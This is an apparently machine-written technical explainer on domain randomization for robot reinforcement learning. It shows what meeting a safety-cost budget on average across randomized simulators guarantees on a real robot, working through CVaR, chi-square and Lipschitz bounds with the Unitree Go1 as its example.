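# Domain randomization and safety constraints: what training across many simulators guarantees on the real system

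## Simulators, constraints and randomized training

Domain randomization is a way of training a controller for a robot or other physical system in simulation. Each practice attempt uses a simulator drawn at random from a large family, whose members differ in quantities such as friction, mass and delay. Engineers hope that a controller that copes with the whole family will also cope with the real machine. Roboticists took up the method around 2017, mostly to get robots to perform a task at all. The method is harder to judge when the controller must also respect a safety limit. By choosing the simulators and how often each one is drawn, engineers then make an assumption about which real machines the limit will hold for.

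In *SPiDR*, for example, As, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained the Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot with twelve motorized joints, to follow commands for forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. The robot also had to keep its joints away from the ends of their range, because a leg that swings too far can hit another leg well before the joint reaches its mechanical stop. Such collisions cause falls or damage the hardware.

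### Why train in simulation

In reinforcement learning, a controller starts out acting more or less at random, and an algorithm then adjusts it to favour actions that earned reward. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, note that on a physical robot, random exploration can be dangerous and the hundreds of thousands or millions of samples often needed could take thousands of hours to collect. A simulated Go1 can fall repeatedly without damage. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, ran 4,096 copies of the robot at once on one graphics card and finished training in about three hours. Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues (2025), in *MuJoCo Playground*, trained a first flat-ground policy for the Go1 within five minutes on two cards, in the simulator that As and colleagues later used.

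No simulator matches the real system exactly. Some errors are wrong parameter values, such as a friction coefficient of 0.8 where the real floor has 0.5. Others, called unmodelled dynamics, are effects that no setting of the simulator reproduces. Tobin and colleagues list flexing parts, play in the gears, wear and fluid forces. Together these differences make up the sim-to-real gap.

Training can make a small simulator error matter more. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, point out that learned controllers are prone to exploit quirks of the simulator, producing movements that are impossible in the real world. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz had significant difficulty with transfer to the Go1 until they replaced the simulator's motor model with a small neural network fitted to recordings from the robot.

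### The constrained decision problem

The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step the system is in a state s, the controller picks an action a, and the system moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). The function p is called the transition model, or the dynamics. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz's policy for the Go1 takes in 48 numbers, including velocities, joint angles, the direction of gravity and the user's command, and outputs twelve target joint positions fifty times a second in training.

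Each step yields a reward r, here for matching the commanded velocity, and a cost c, which is never negative. As and colleagues set c to 1 whenever any joint is in the outermost 25% of its range, and to 0 otherwise. Added up over time, these give two scores for a policy:

$$J_p(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad C_p(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

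The discount factor γ, a number just below 1, gives later steps less weight. With γ = 0.99 and fifty steps a second, a violation two seconds ahead has a weight of about 0.37. A robot that broke the joint limit on every step would have C = 100.

A constrained MDP puts a budget d on the cost:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_p(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C_p(\pi)\le d$$

With d = 5, the Go1 may spend at most a twentieth of its discounted time in the outer part of the joint range, and the goal is to find the policy that walks best within that limit. The cost has a subscript p because it depends on the dynamics as well as the policy, so the same policy can meet the limit on one floor and exceed it on another.

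An engineer could instead subtract a penalty from the reward, as Dowdy and Chagas Vaz did. Their early policies would touch a joint limit for a single time step, and they stopped this by giving the violation a weight of −100. But nobody knows the right weight beforehand. Working on a Unitree G1 humanoid, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a well-chosen penalty did about as well as their constrained method, but that the correct weight depended heavily on the task. Engineers can at least debate the size of a budget in advance, because they know what it means.

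### What a limit on expected cost permits

C is an expectation, so a policy can meet its budget d and still far exceed it in some episodes. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that its own definition of safety does not guarantee that any particular run stays within d.

Two invented policies for the Go1 are judged over episodes of 1,000 steps, without discounting and with a budget of 10. The fidgeting policy lets a joint stray into the outer range for ten steps in every episode. The toppling policy has no violations in 99 episodes out of 100, but in the other one the robot falls at once and lies with its legs jammed for all 1,000 steps. Both policies have an expected cost of exactly 10. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares other kinds of constraint that do distinguish between them.

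| Requirement | Formula | Fidgeting policy | Toppling policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost within budget | $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t c_t]\le 10$ | passes | passes |
| Small probability of any violation | $\mathbb{P}(c_t=1 \text{ for some } t)\le 0.01$ | fails | passes |
| Total cost within budget in every episode | $\mathbb{P}(\sum_t c_t\le 10)=1$ | passes | fails |
| Outright ban on the unsafe states | $\mathbb{P}(c_t=0)=1$ for every $t$ | fails | fails |

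The right choice among these notions of safety depends on the harm. An expected total describes joint wear well because wear accumulates, but it is a poor measure for a broken leg, since 99 good walks do not offset the break. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) describes limits that apply at each step separately, so a low cost at one moment cannot offset an excess at another. Another option is to keep the cumulative budget for training and add a check during operation. In *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the check replaces any action whose cost exceeds a threshold computed from the remaining budget and time.

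A limit on expected cost can also bound the probability of failure, because the probability of at least one violation never exceeds the expected number of violations. An expected count of 0.01 therefore guarantees a failure probability of at most 1%. But that limit on the count is a thousand times tighter than the one in the example, and it rejects the toppling policy, which already met the 1% failure limit. Mestres and colleagues still used this approach for their humanoid, since training directly on the failure probability tended to stall, possibly because the signal is sparse. Discounting weakens the guarantee because late violations hardly count. By Mestres and colleagues' formula, with γ = 0.99 and an episode of 500 steps, a nominal failure limit of 1% guarantees a limit of only about 30%.

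Expected cumulative cost remains one of the most popular ways to formulate a safety constraint. It has the same mathematical form as the reward, so existing learning algorithms can handle it with little change. It is also the form researchers usually combine with domain randomization.

### One round of domain randomization

The vector ξ holds the simulator parameters, and p̂<sub>ξ</sub> is the dynamics they produce. The randomization distribution μ determines how often each ξ is drawn, and the randomization range Ξ is the set of values ξ can take. For the Go1, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz drew foot friction between 0.4 and 1.1 and scaled the mass of each body part by a factor between 0.8 and 1.3. They also shoved the simulated robot every 10 to 15 seconds.

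1. Draw ξ from μ, say a friction of 0.55 and body parts 12% too heavy. Physical properties of this kind stay fixed until the episode ends. The policy does not receive ξ as an input.
2. Run the current policy for one episode in the simulator with dynamics p̂<sub>ξ</sub>. In practice thousands of simulators, each with its own ξ, run in parallel.
3. Record the reward and cost at every step, and from these estimate the average J and the average C over the whole batch.
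4. Adjust the policy to increase J − λ(C − d). The number λ ≥ 0 is the multiplier on the constraint, and it acts as the penalty weight that an engineer would otherwise have to guess.
5. Adjust the multiplier: λ becomes λ + η(C − d), or zero if that is negative, where η is a small step size. If the batch averaged C = 8 against a budget of 5 and η is 0.1, λ rises by 0.3, and violations weigh more in the next round.

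As and colleagues also used a variant without a multiplier, in which each update raises the reward if the estimated cost is within budget and lowers the cost if it is not. Either way, the loop is an attempt to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[J_{\hat p_\xi}(\pi)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[C_{\hat p_\xi}(\pi)\big]\le d$$

The second half of this line is the averaged constraint. The multiplier update in step 5 uses only the mean safety cost over all the simulators, so the update is the same whether that cost came evenly from all of them or almost entirely from the slippery ones.

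Because the policy does not know ξ, memory can help it. For example, a robot whose feet have just slid twice is probably on a slippery floor and could shorten its stride. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) describes randomized training as a "latent MDP", in which one MDP is drawn at random at the start of an episode and remains hidden. The best policy for such a problem is generally history-dependent, meaning that its action depends on what has happened so far as well as on the current state.

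### Images, dynamics and the origin of the method

"Domain randomization" can mean randomizing a simulator's images or randomizing its dynamics. Tobin and colleagues randomized images in 2017, in the older of the two landmark papers. They trained a network to locate objects on a table from rendered images with random textures, lights and camera positions, and it found real objects to within about 1.5 cm without having seen a real photograph in its simulated training. Randomizing images changes what the camera records but not the transition model, so it gives no protection against a floor that is more slippery than expected. The discussion of safety constraints that follows concerns only randomized dynamics.

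That idea also predates 2017. Tobin and colleagues credit earlier groups with training on ensembles of dynamics models and with randomizing friction and delay. The best-known demonstration came later in 2017, when Peng and colleagues taught a robot arm to push a puck to a target. They randomized 95 parameters, including the mass of each arm segment, which ranged from a quarter of its default value to four times that value. They then ran the policies on the real arm with no further training (zero-shot transfer). A policy without memory, trained without randomization, failed in all ten real trials. With randomization, the same kind of network succeeded in 67% of 12 trials, and a network with memory succeeded in 89% of 28.

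These samples are small, but the differences are large. The team's choice of what to randomize also had a large effect. When they held the time between actions fixed in training, success on the real arm fell from 89% to 29%. He and Xu (2026) conclude in their survey, *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, that randomization ranges "stay largely empirical". They also describe a 2018 result on a four-legged robot, where randomizing the dynamics was not enough for transfer until the researchers improved the motor model.

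Peng and colleagues maximized average reward with no safety constraint, and a puck that missed its target did no harm. Researchers have since applied the same method to problems that limit unsafe behavior, where a mistake can break the robot.

### From many simulators to one robot

As and colleagues trained Go1 policies on the averaged problem and ran each one ten times on the real robot. The policies met the budget in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on the robot, and a remote-controlled race car gave the same result. The researchers suggest two possible reasons. Averaging may have hidden high costs in some simulators, and the real robot may have resembled one of those. Or the real dynamics, written p* from here on, may have differed from every simulator in the family.

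Averaging C over μ mixes two kinds of chance. Within one simulator, chance varies from episode to episode, so the next episode may go better than a bad one. Training also draws ξ at random, but the real Go1 does not get a new body for every walk. If the toppling policy's one bad episode in a hundred came from one particular combination of friction and mass, a robot with that combination would fall every time. Keeping the average of C over μ at or below d therefore does not guarantee that C is at most d on a single real system.

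Some researchers think randomized training gives enough evidence of safety on the real system, provided the randomization is broad and the policy has enough memory to work out which system it is in. Researchers in robust optimization want the safety limit to hold for every model in a stated set, including the worst. A Bayesian would treat μ, the distribution over simulator parameters, as a belief about the real parameters and revise it as measurements come in. Some engineers doubt that simulation can settle the matter at all and will call a policy safe only after tests on the real system.

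## What a constraint met on average guarantees

A constraint met on average across simulators limits the cost in each one, though it doesn't guarantee that a single real robot stays within budget. Because costs are never negative, low costs in some simulators can offset only a limited excess in another. The limit for each simulator depends on how often training draws it.

Suppose training uses ten equally likely simulators of the Go1, with floors ranging from dry carpet to wet tile. The cost is the number of steps with a joint-limit violation in a 1,000-step episode, without discounting, and the budget is d = 25. The trained policy has an expected cost of 10 in each of eight simulators, 40 in the ninth and 130 in the tenth. The mean is (8 × 10 + 40 + 130)/10 = 25, so the policy meets the averaged constraint. But it exceeds the budget in two of the ten simulators, and in the worst one its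 expected cost is 5.2 times the budget.

### The ceiling for a single simulator

Fix a policy and write C(ξ) for its expected cost in the simulator with parameters ξ. If there are finitely many simulators, and training draws each with probability μ(ξ), the averaged constraint is

$$\sum_{\xi}\mu(\xi)\,C(\xi)\le d$$

No term in this sum is negative, so no single term can exceed the total. Hence μ(ξ)C(ξ) ≤ d for every ξ, and dividing by μ(ξ) gives

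$$C(\xi)\le \frac{d}{\mu(\xi)}$$

With N equally likely simulators, μ(ξ) = 1/N and the ceiling is N·d. In the example, the ceiling is 250 violations, while the actual worst case is 130. The ceiling cannot be lowered without further assumptions, because another policy could cause 250 violations in one simulator and none in the other nine and still meet the constraint.

The ceiling is useless when the family of simulators is large. In the discounted Go1 problem, the budget is 5 and the maximum cost is 100, so any simulator with a probability of 1/20 or less can reach the maximum cost while the policy still meets the constraint. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz used 4,096 parallel simulators, each of which made up far less than a twentieth of the total.

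The constraint does limit how many simulators can be that bad. If a share s of them cost at least k times the budget d, they alone contribute at least s·k·d to the mean, so s is at most 1/k. This is Markov's inequality, and *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of worst-case methods for uncertain probabilities, notes that some distributions reach this bound exactly. With the Go1's budget of 5, at most 5% of simulators can reach a cost of 100. But almost all of them can be slightly over budget. A policy that costs 5.05 in 99% of simulators and nothing in the rest has a mean just under 5.

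### Drawing the simulators in other proportions

A manufacturer may care about a whole fleet of robots, or all the floors in a building. Let Q be the distribution of these real systems, and assume for now that each of them matches some simulator in the randomization range. The density ratio w(ξ) = Q(ξ)/μ(ξ) is the factor by which a system is more common in deployment than in training. If this ratio is at most κ everywhere, then

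$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[C]=\sum_{\xi}Q(\xi)C(\xi)=\sum_{\xi}w(\xi)\mu(\xi)C(\xi)\le\kappa\sum_{\xi}\mu(\xi)C(\xi)\le\kappa d$$

The first inequality again relies on costs being non-negative, and the second is the averaged constraint.

If friction is drawn uniformly from 0.4 to 1.1, the range Dowdy and Chagas Vaz used, a hospital whose floors all have friction between 0.4 and 0.5 covers a seventh of that range. So κ is 7, and a policy trained to a budget of 5 could average as much as 35 in that hospital. For a single real system, Q puts all its probability on one ξ, so κ = 1/μ(ξ) and the bound is again d/μ(ξ). If the real system lies outside the range, its probability under μ is zero, so the ratio is infinite and there is no finite bound.

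Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write that domain randomization lacks robustness guarantees. Strictly speaking, it does guarantee a bound of κd, but that is κ times the budget d that the engineer set.

### CVaR and the worst distribution

The bound κd covers every policy that meets the averaged constraint. For a particular policy, the worst Q puts as much probability as the ratio allows on the simulator with the highest cost, then on the one with the next highest, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1. In the example with κ = 5, each simulator has probability 0.1 under μ and can have at most 0.5 under Q. The worst Q therefore gives probability 0.5 to each of the two simulators with the highest costs, for a mean cost of (40 + 130)/2 = 85, compared with the general bound of 5 × 25 = 125.

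The figure of 85 is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) over the worst fifth of simulators. In general, CVaR is the average cost over the worst fraction 1/κ of cases. An equivalent formula appears in *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026), with 1/(1 − α) in place of κ:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{1/\kappa}(C)=\min_{t}\Big\{t+\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[(C-t)_+\big]\Big\},\qquad (x)_+=\max(x,0)$$

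The subscript here is the size of the worst fraction. The formula leads to a short proof that no permitted Q has a higher mean cost. For any number t and any Q with density ratio at most κ,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[C]=t+\mathbb{E}_Q[C-t]\le t+\mathbb{E}_Q[(C-t)_+]\le t+\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[(C-t)_+]$$

This holds for every t, including the one that makes the right-hand side smallest, so the mean under Q is at most the CVaR. Q reaches this bound if it gives each simulator as much weight as κ allows, starting with the highest-cost ones. If t is the lowest cost among the simulators that Q gives weight to, they all cost at least t, so the first inequality becomes an equality. Q also has the maximum ratio κ wherever the cost is above t, so the second inequality becomes an equality too. In the example, t = 40 and the formula gives 40 + 5 × 0.1 × 90 = 85. Setting t = 0 gives κ times the mean, a looser bound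 of 125.

A constraint on CVaR therefore restores the original budget:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{1/\kappa}(C)\le d\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}_Q[C]\le d\ \text{ for every } Q \text{ with } Q/\mu\le\kappa$$

This is the averaged constraint when κ = 1, and with N equally likely simulators and κ = N it requires each one to stay within budget. The policy in the example fails for κ = 5 because 85 is well above 25.

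The training loop needs only a small change. The algorithm estimates the cost separately for each simulator, sorts the estimates, and uses the mean of the worst 1/κ of them in the multiplier update. If each simulator runs only one episode, the sorting also picks out episodes that were merely unlucky, so the estimated CVaR tends to be too high, which errs on the side of caution. He and Xu list an early related method, EPOpt (2017), which optimizes CVaR over an ensemble of models, but for reward. Queeney and Benosman apply risk measures of this kind at every time step.

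Limiting CVaR over simulators does not protect against unlucky runs within a simulator. If the toppling policy fell equally often on every kind of floor, a limit on CVaR would be no stricter than the same limit on the mean.

An engineer could also keep the averaged constraint and cut the training budget to d/κ, since κ × d/κ = d. That is safe but often stricter than necessary. With κ = 5 in the example, the mean cost could be at most 5. This would reject a policy whose cost is 10 in all ten simulators, even though 10 is far below the budget of 25. The CVaR of that policy is also 10, so the CVaR constraint accepts it.

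### A bound based on the spread of costs

The number κ reflects only the largest density ratio. A distribution Q that doubles the frequency of one rare simulator has κ = 2 even if it barely differs from μ elsewhere. The chi-square divergence measures the difference over the whole range:

$$\chi^2(Q,\mu)=\sum_{\xi}\mu(\xi)\big(w(\xi)-1\big)^2$$

It is zero when Q equals μ. Let m be the mean cost under μ. The extra cost under Q is then

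$$\mathbb{E}_Q[C]-m=\sum_\xi\mu(\xi)\big(w(\xi)-1\big)C(\xi)=\sum_\xi\mu(\xi)\big(w(\xi)-1\big)\big(C(\xi)-m\big)$$

Subtracting m in the last step changes nothing, because w − 1 has a mean of zero under μ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds a sum of products like this one by the product of two square roots:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[C]-m\le\sqrt{\sum_\xi\mu(\xi)(w(\xi)-1)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_\xi\mu(\xi)(C(\xi)-m)^2}=\sqrt{\chi^2(Q,\mu)\,\mathrm{Var}_\mu(C)}$$

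Since m is at most d, the mean cost under Q is at most d plus this square root. This bound holds even if costs can be negative, but it depends on the variance of the costs. In the example the variance is 1,305, a standard deviation of about 36. The table compares the two bounds with the actual cost for several choices of Q.

| Real systems in deployment | κ | Ratio bound κd | Chi-square bound | Actual mean cost |
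|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same proportions as in training | 1 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Costliest simulator twice as common | 2 | 50 | 37.0 | 36.7 |
| Only the costliest five | 2 | 50 | 61.1 | 40 |
| Only the costliest two | 5 | 125 | 97.2 | 85 |
| Only the costliest one | 10 | 250 | 133.4 | 130 |

Neither bound is always tighter. The chi-square bound is nearly exact when Q shifts probability roughly in proportion to how far each cost lies above the mean. *DARC* (2026), which applies the same inequality to choosing among a language model's answers, gives the condition for the bound to be exact, which is that the proportional shift must not require a negative probability. The example meets that condition at a divergence of 4, the value for the costliest two simulators, so some Q at that divergence reaches the bound of 97.2 by giving about 68% of its probability to the costliest simulator. For larger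 divergences the bound can be too pessimistic, and *Computing lower expectations with respect to total variation distance and chi-squared divergence* (2026) derives exact formulas for finite sets.

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, treat the spread of costs as a measure of fragility. They show that for small chi-square departures from the assumed distribution, the worst-case cost grows in proportion to the standard deviation. One decision can therefore have a lower mean cost than another and still be more sensitive to errors in the model. The averaged constraint does not measure that sensitivity. The policy in the example passes it even though it costs 130 on the worst floor. A policy that cost 26 in all ten simulators would fail, although its mean cost would be 26 under every Q.

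### Plain randomization as a special case

Distributionally robust optimization minimizes the worst expected cost over a set of probability distributions, called the ambiguity set. In Gotoh and colleagues' formulation, the size of this set is adjustable, and at size zero it contains only the nominal distribution, the one the modeller started with. Plain domain randomization is this case, with μ as the nominal distribution. It guarantees the budget d when real systems occur in the same proportions as the simulators did in training. For any other distribution, it guarantees only a larger effective budget, such as κd.

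Adding easy simulators to μ can weaken this guarantee. Suppose an engineer adds ten floors with excellent grip to the example, and the policy has a cost of 5 on each. The mean over all twenty simulators falls from 25 to 15, although the robot is no safer on wet tile. Further training could then raise the cost on wet tile from 130 to 330 without violating the averaged constraint.

Very hard simulators have the opposite effect. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) warns that overly broad randomization can introduce scenarios that no policy can solve. If 2% of the Go1's simulators have a cost of 100 whatever the policy does, they use up 2 of the budget of 5. The other 98% must average at most about 3.06, and the robot may become more cautious on floors where it was already safe enough. This may partly explain why wide ranges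 lead to "robust but inefficient real-world policies", in the words of *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025).

There is no standard value for κ. In other applications, people often size the ambiguity set to contain the true distribution with, for example, 95% confidence. Gotoh and colleagues object that such a level need not be related to good performance. They recommend solving the problem for several sizes and plotting mean cost against sensitivity. For a robot, the equivalent would be to train with several values of κ and measure how much each increase reduces the reward. The engineer would still have to decide how unusual a real system the robot must handle, but could make that decision explicitly.

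### A continuous range of simulators

When friction is drawn uniformly from an interval, each exact value has probability zero, so the ceiling d/μ(ξ*) for a real system with parameters ξ* is infinite. Without another assumption, a policy could have any cost at ξ* and still meet the averaged constraint.

The usual remedy is to assume that similar simulators have similar costs. C is L-Lipschitz if changing ξ by a distance ε changes the cost by at most Lε. Let B be the ball of all parameter values within distance ε of ξ*. The bound then takes three steps.

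1. Every simulator in B costs at least C(ξ*) − Lε.
2. Simulators outside B cost at least zero, so the mean over the whole range is at least μ(B)·(C(ξ*) − Lε).
3. That mean is at most d. Dividing by μ(B) and rearranging gives

$$C(\xi^*)\le\frac{d}{\mu(B)}+L\varepsilon$$

Chen and colleagues use the same argument to bound lost reward.

A larger ball contains more probability, which reduces the first term, but it also includes simulators less similar to the real system, which increases the second. Suppose friction is uniform between 0.4 and 1.1, the budget is 5, and the cost changes by at most 5 for every 0.1 of friction, so L = 50. For a floor in the middle of the range, the best radius is about 0.19 and the bound is 18.7, nearly four times the budget. For a floor at the slippery end, half of the ball lies outside the range and has no probability, so the best bound rises to 26.5, even though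 the robot probably needs protection most there.

These bounds are somewhat pessimistic, but a cost with a mean of exactly 5 can still go far above 5 in parts of the range. If it falls away at the steepest permitted rate on both sides, it can peak at 13.2 in the middle of the range. The peak can be 18.7 at the slippery end.

A CVaR constraint does much better here. Consider the distribution Q that draws only from B, in the same proportions as μ. Its density ratio is 1/μ(B). If κ is at least that large, the constraint keeps the mean cost within B at or below d, and so

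$$C(\xi^*)\le d+L\varepsilon$$

With κ = 10, the constraint applies to the worst tenth of simulators. Away from the ends of the friction range, a ball of radius 0.035 contains a tenth of the probability, so the cost on any floor there is at most 5 + 50 × 0.035 = 6.75. At the very ends, the radius has to be 0.07, which raises the limit to 5 + 50 × 0.07 = 8.5.

All of this depends on L, which engineers rarely know. L depends on the trained policy as well as the simulator, so it can change during training. Legged robots can also fail abruptly. Slightly lower friction may turn a small slip into a fall, and L is then very large near that friction value. Testing the policy on a fine grid of friction values would help reveal such jumps, but a fine grid is impractical with many parameters.

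### Wider ranges and more parameters

The usual advice is to randomize broadly. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes the aim as ensuring that the real world falls within the range of the training simulators. A wider range makes that more likely, but it also spreads the same total probability over more simulators. If the friction interval doubles in width and the draws remain uniform, a ball of fixed radius inside it has half its previous probability. Even with the best new radius, the bound for a floor with friction in the middle of the interval rises from 18.7 to 26.5.

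Adding parameters reduces the probability much faster. Suppose every parameter is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and drawn independently and uniformly, and distance is the largest change in any single parameter. A ball of radius 0.1 is then a box that covers a fifth of each parameter's range, so with n parameters it has probability 0.2ⁿ.

| Randomized parameters | Probability of the box | First term of the bound, for d = 5 |
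|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 25 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 125 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 625 |
| 10 | about 1 in 10 million | about 49 million |

With two parameters, the first term already exceeds the maximum cost of 100. With the 95 parameters that Peng and colleagues randomized, a box of this radius would have a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁶.

This calculation overstates the difficulty if many parameters hardly affect safety. If the cost depends on only three of the 95 parameters, the box needs to be narrow in only those three directions. The bound also remains useful in any number of dimensions if the cost barely varies. A box of radius 1 covers the whole range, so the bound becomes d + L, where L is now the most that the cost can change across the range. A policy that is nearly as safe on wet tile as on carpet therefore keeps a good guarantee however many parameters the engineer randomizes. But the averaged constraint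 does not directly favor such a policy during training.

### The error from finitely many simulators

The bounds so far assume that the true mean over μ is at most d. Training only estimates this mean from a finite number of simulators, which is why As and colleagues describe domain randomization as a sample average approximation of the averaged problem.

The sampling error in the mean can be small. If the discounted cost of an episode lies between 0 and 100 and has a mean of 5, its standard deviation is at most about 22. With one episode in each of 4,096 independently drawn simulators, the standard error of the estimated mean is at most 22/64, or about 0.34. This bound assumes that the policy was fixed before the simulators were drawn. If the algorithm chose the policy using the same simulators, the estimate tends to be too low, because the policy may suit those particular draws. A fresh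 set of simulators gives a fairer estimate.

Rare dangerous conditions are harder to estimate. A region with probability 0.001 appears about four times in 4,096 draws and has a 1.7% chance of never appearing. CVaR over the worst hundredth of cases uses about 41 of the 4,096 simulators, so its estimate is much noisier than the estimate of the mean.

Ambiguity sets can account for sampling error too. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* reviews results in which the worst-case mean over a small set around the sampled distribution is an upper confidence limit on the true mean. For a fixed confidence level and a large number of samples N, the radius of that set can shrink in proportion to 1/N. An ambiguity set meant to cover differences between μ and the real systems cannot shrink in this way, because sampling more simulators improves the estimate of the average over μ without bringing μ closer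 to the real systems.

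## The view that broad randomization is enough

The bounds so far hold for any policy that meets the averaged constraint, even a badly trained one. Supporters of broad randomization can reply that training searches for the policy that does best on average, and that a policy with memory can identify the system it is controlling and adjust. He and Xu describe a 2021 controller for the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot, that does this within a fraction of a second. If a policy adjusts well to every simulator in the range, it won't do badly in some of them while meeting the constraint on average. Engineers would then only have to make the range wide enough to include the real system.

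### Acting while the simulator stays hidden

Chen and colleagues formalize this argument with the latent MDP, in which the simulator drawn for an episode stays hidden. They assume M equally likely simulators that differ only in their dynamics. An episode lasts H steps, and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. Some early actions may be worth taking mainly for the information they provide.

Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give a small example of what memory adds. A controller must keep a number x near zero while x changes according to

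$$x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+u_t,\qquad a\in\{-1.1,\;1.1\}$$

The controller's action is u. Without control, the magnitude of x grows by 10% a step. A linear controller without memory, u<sub>t</sub> = kx<sub>t</sub>, multiplies x by a + k at every step, so to shrink x in both cases, 1.1 + k and −1.1 + k would both have to lie between −1 and 1. No k works, because the two numbers are 2.2 apart and the interval is only 2 wide.

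The controller u<sub>t</sub> = −0.21x<sub>t−1</sub>, which uses one earlier value, stabilizes both systems. After the first few steps, successive values of x have the same sign if a = 1.1 and alternate in sign if a = −1.1. The correction therefore has the right sign in both systems without an explicit estimate of a, and x shrinks by about 15% a step.

### Bounds on the lost reward

Chen and colleagues measure the transfer loss, which is the reward a policy π gives up on the real system compared with the best policy for that system:

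$$\mathrm{Loss}(\pi)=J^{\star}_{p^*}-J_{p^*}(\pi)$$

J is now the undiscounted reward over H steps, so the loss is at most H. The theorems assume that the real system is one of the simulators and that training finds the history-dependent policy with the best average performance across them. They also assume a finite diameter D, meaning that from any state some policy can reach any other state in at most D steps on average.

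| Family of simulators | Upper bound on the transfer loss |
|---|---|
| M simulators, all separated by δ | $O\big(D M^3\log(MH)\log^2(SMH/\delta)/\delta^4\big)$ |
| M simulators, no separation | $O\big(D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}\big)$ |
| Infinitely many simulators | $O\big(D\sqrt{d_e H\log(H\mathcal N)}/\mu(B)+L\varepsilon\big)$ |

The notation O(·) leaves out constant factors, and S is the number of states. Two simulators are separated by δ if, for at least one state and action, their next-state probabilities differ by a total of at least δ. With separation, the episode length H appears only inside logarithms, so the loss hardly grows as the episode gets longer. The policy can take a one-time loss to identify the system and then act almost optimally.

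Without separation, some simulators may be too similar to tell apart, and the loss can grow with √H. An episode four times as long then has about twice the total loss, or half the loss per step. Chen and colleagues show that no policy can avoid this in general, because every policy has a loss of at least order √(DMH) on some real system in some family of M simulators. The simplest case is a row of M slot machines, one of which pays slightly more often than the others. If the difference is small enough, finding that machine takes much of the episode.

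Like the bound on safety cost, the bound for an infinite family divides by μ(B), the probability of drawing a simulator within distance ε of the real system. L now refers to the trained policy's reward instead of its cost. The other two symbols measure the family's complexity. The eluder dimension d<sub>e</sub> is roughly the largest number of observations that can each add information to the earlier ones, and 𝒩 is the number of representative models needed to approximate the whole family.

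All three bounds get worse as the family of simulators grows. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) derives a tighter bound for separated simulators, but it still grows as M³ log(MH), so doubling the number of simulators, M, multiplies the bound by about eight.

The bounds are also too loose to give a useful number for a robot. Suppose there are ten simulators without separation, D is 50 steps (one second for the Go1) and the hidden constant is 1. The bound drops below H, the largest possible loss, only after about 50 million steps, or more than eleven days of walking.

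When the family of simulators is very large, trying to identify the system can even lower the average reward. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, a familiar action always gives a reward of 0.5. An alternative gives less than 0.25 in every simulator except one, where it gives 1. With 4H + 5 simulators, trying the alternative even once loses more reward on average than it can gain, so the policy with the highest average reward never tries it. If the real system matches the exception, that policy loses 0.5 at every step, even though it has memory and was trained perfectly.

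### How the proof works

Nobody knows exactly what the trained policy does, so Chen and colleagues compare it with a policy they construct themselves. For separated simulators, the constructed policy first identifies the system by elimination:

1. Pick two of the remaining candidates and find the state and action for which their predictions differ most.
2. Travel to that state. The fastest route depends on the unknown dynamics, so follow each candidate's fastest route for 2D steps in turn. The route for the real system arrives in time with probability at least one half.
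3. Take the action and record the next state. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are enough observations, a number proportional to 1/δ⁴ apart from logarithms.
4. Discard the candidate that explains the observations less well, and return to step 1.
5. When one candidate remains, follow the best policy for it until the episode ends.

One pass through all the routes takes at most 2MD steps, and there are M − 1 eliminations. The number of steps needed for identification is therefore proportional to DM²/δ⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors. The constructed policy loses at most one unit of reward per step, so its total loss is at most some number K of that order, whichever simulator matches the real system.

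The trained policy has the highest average reward, so its average loss cannot exceed that of the constructed policy π̂. Its loss is also never negative, because no policy can beat the best one for a given simulator. So

$$\frac1M\,\mathrm{Loss}_{\text{real}}(\pi_{\mathrm{DR}})\le\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathrm{Loss}_i(\pi_{\mathrm{DR}})\le\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathrm{Loss}_i(\hat\pi)\le K$$

and the loss on the real system is at most MK. This last step is the source of the third factor of M.

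Without separation, the constructed policy acts as if the most rewarding candidate were the real one until the observations contradict this. Its loss is of order D√(MH log(MH)), and multiplying this by M gives the second bound in the table.

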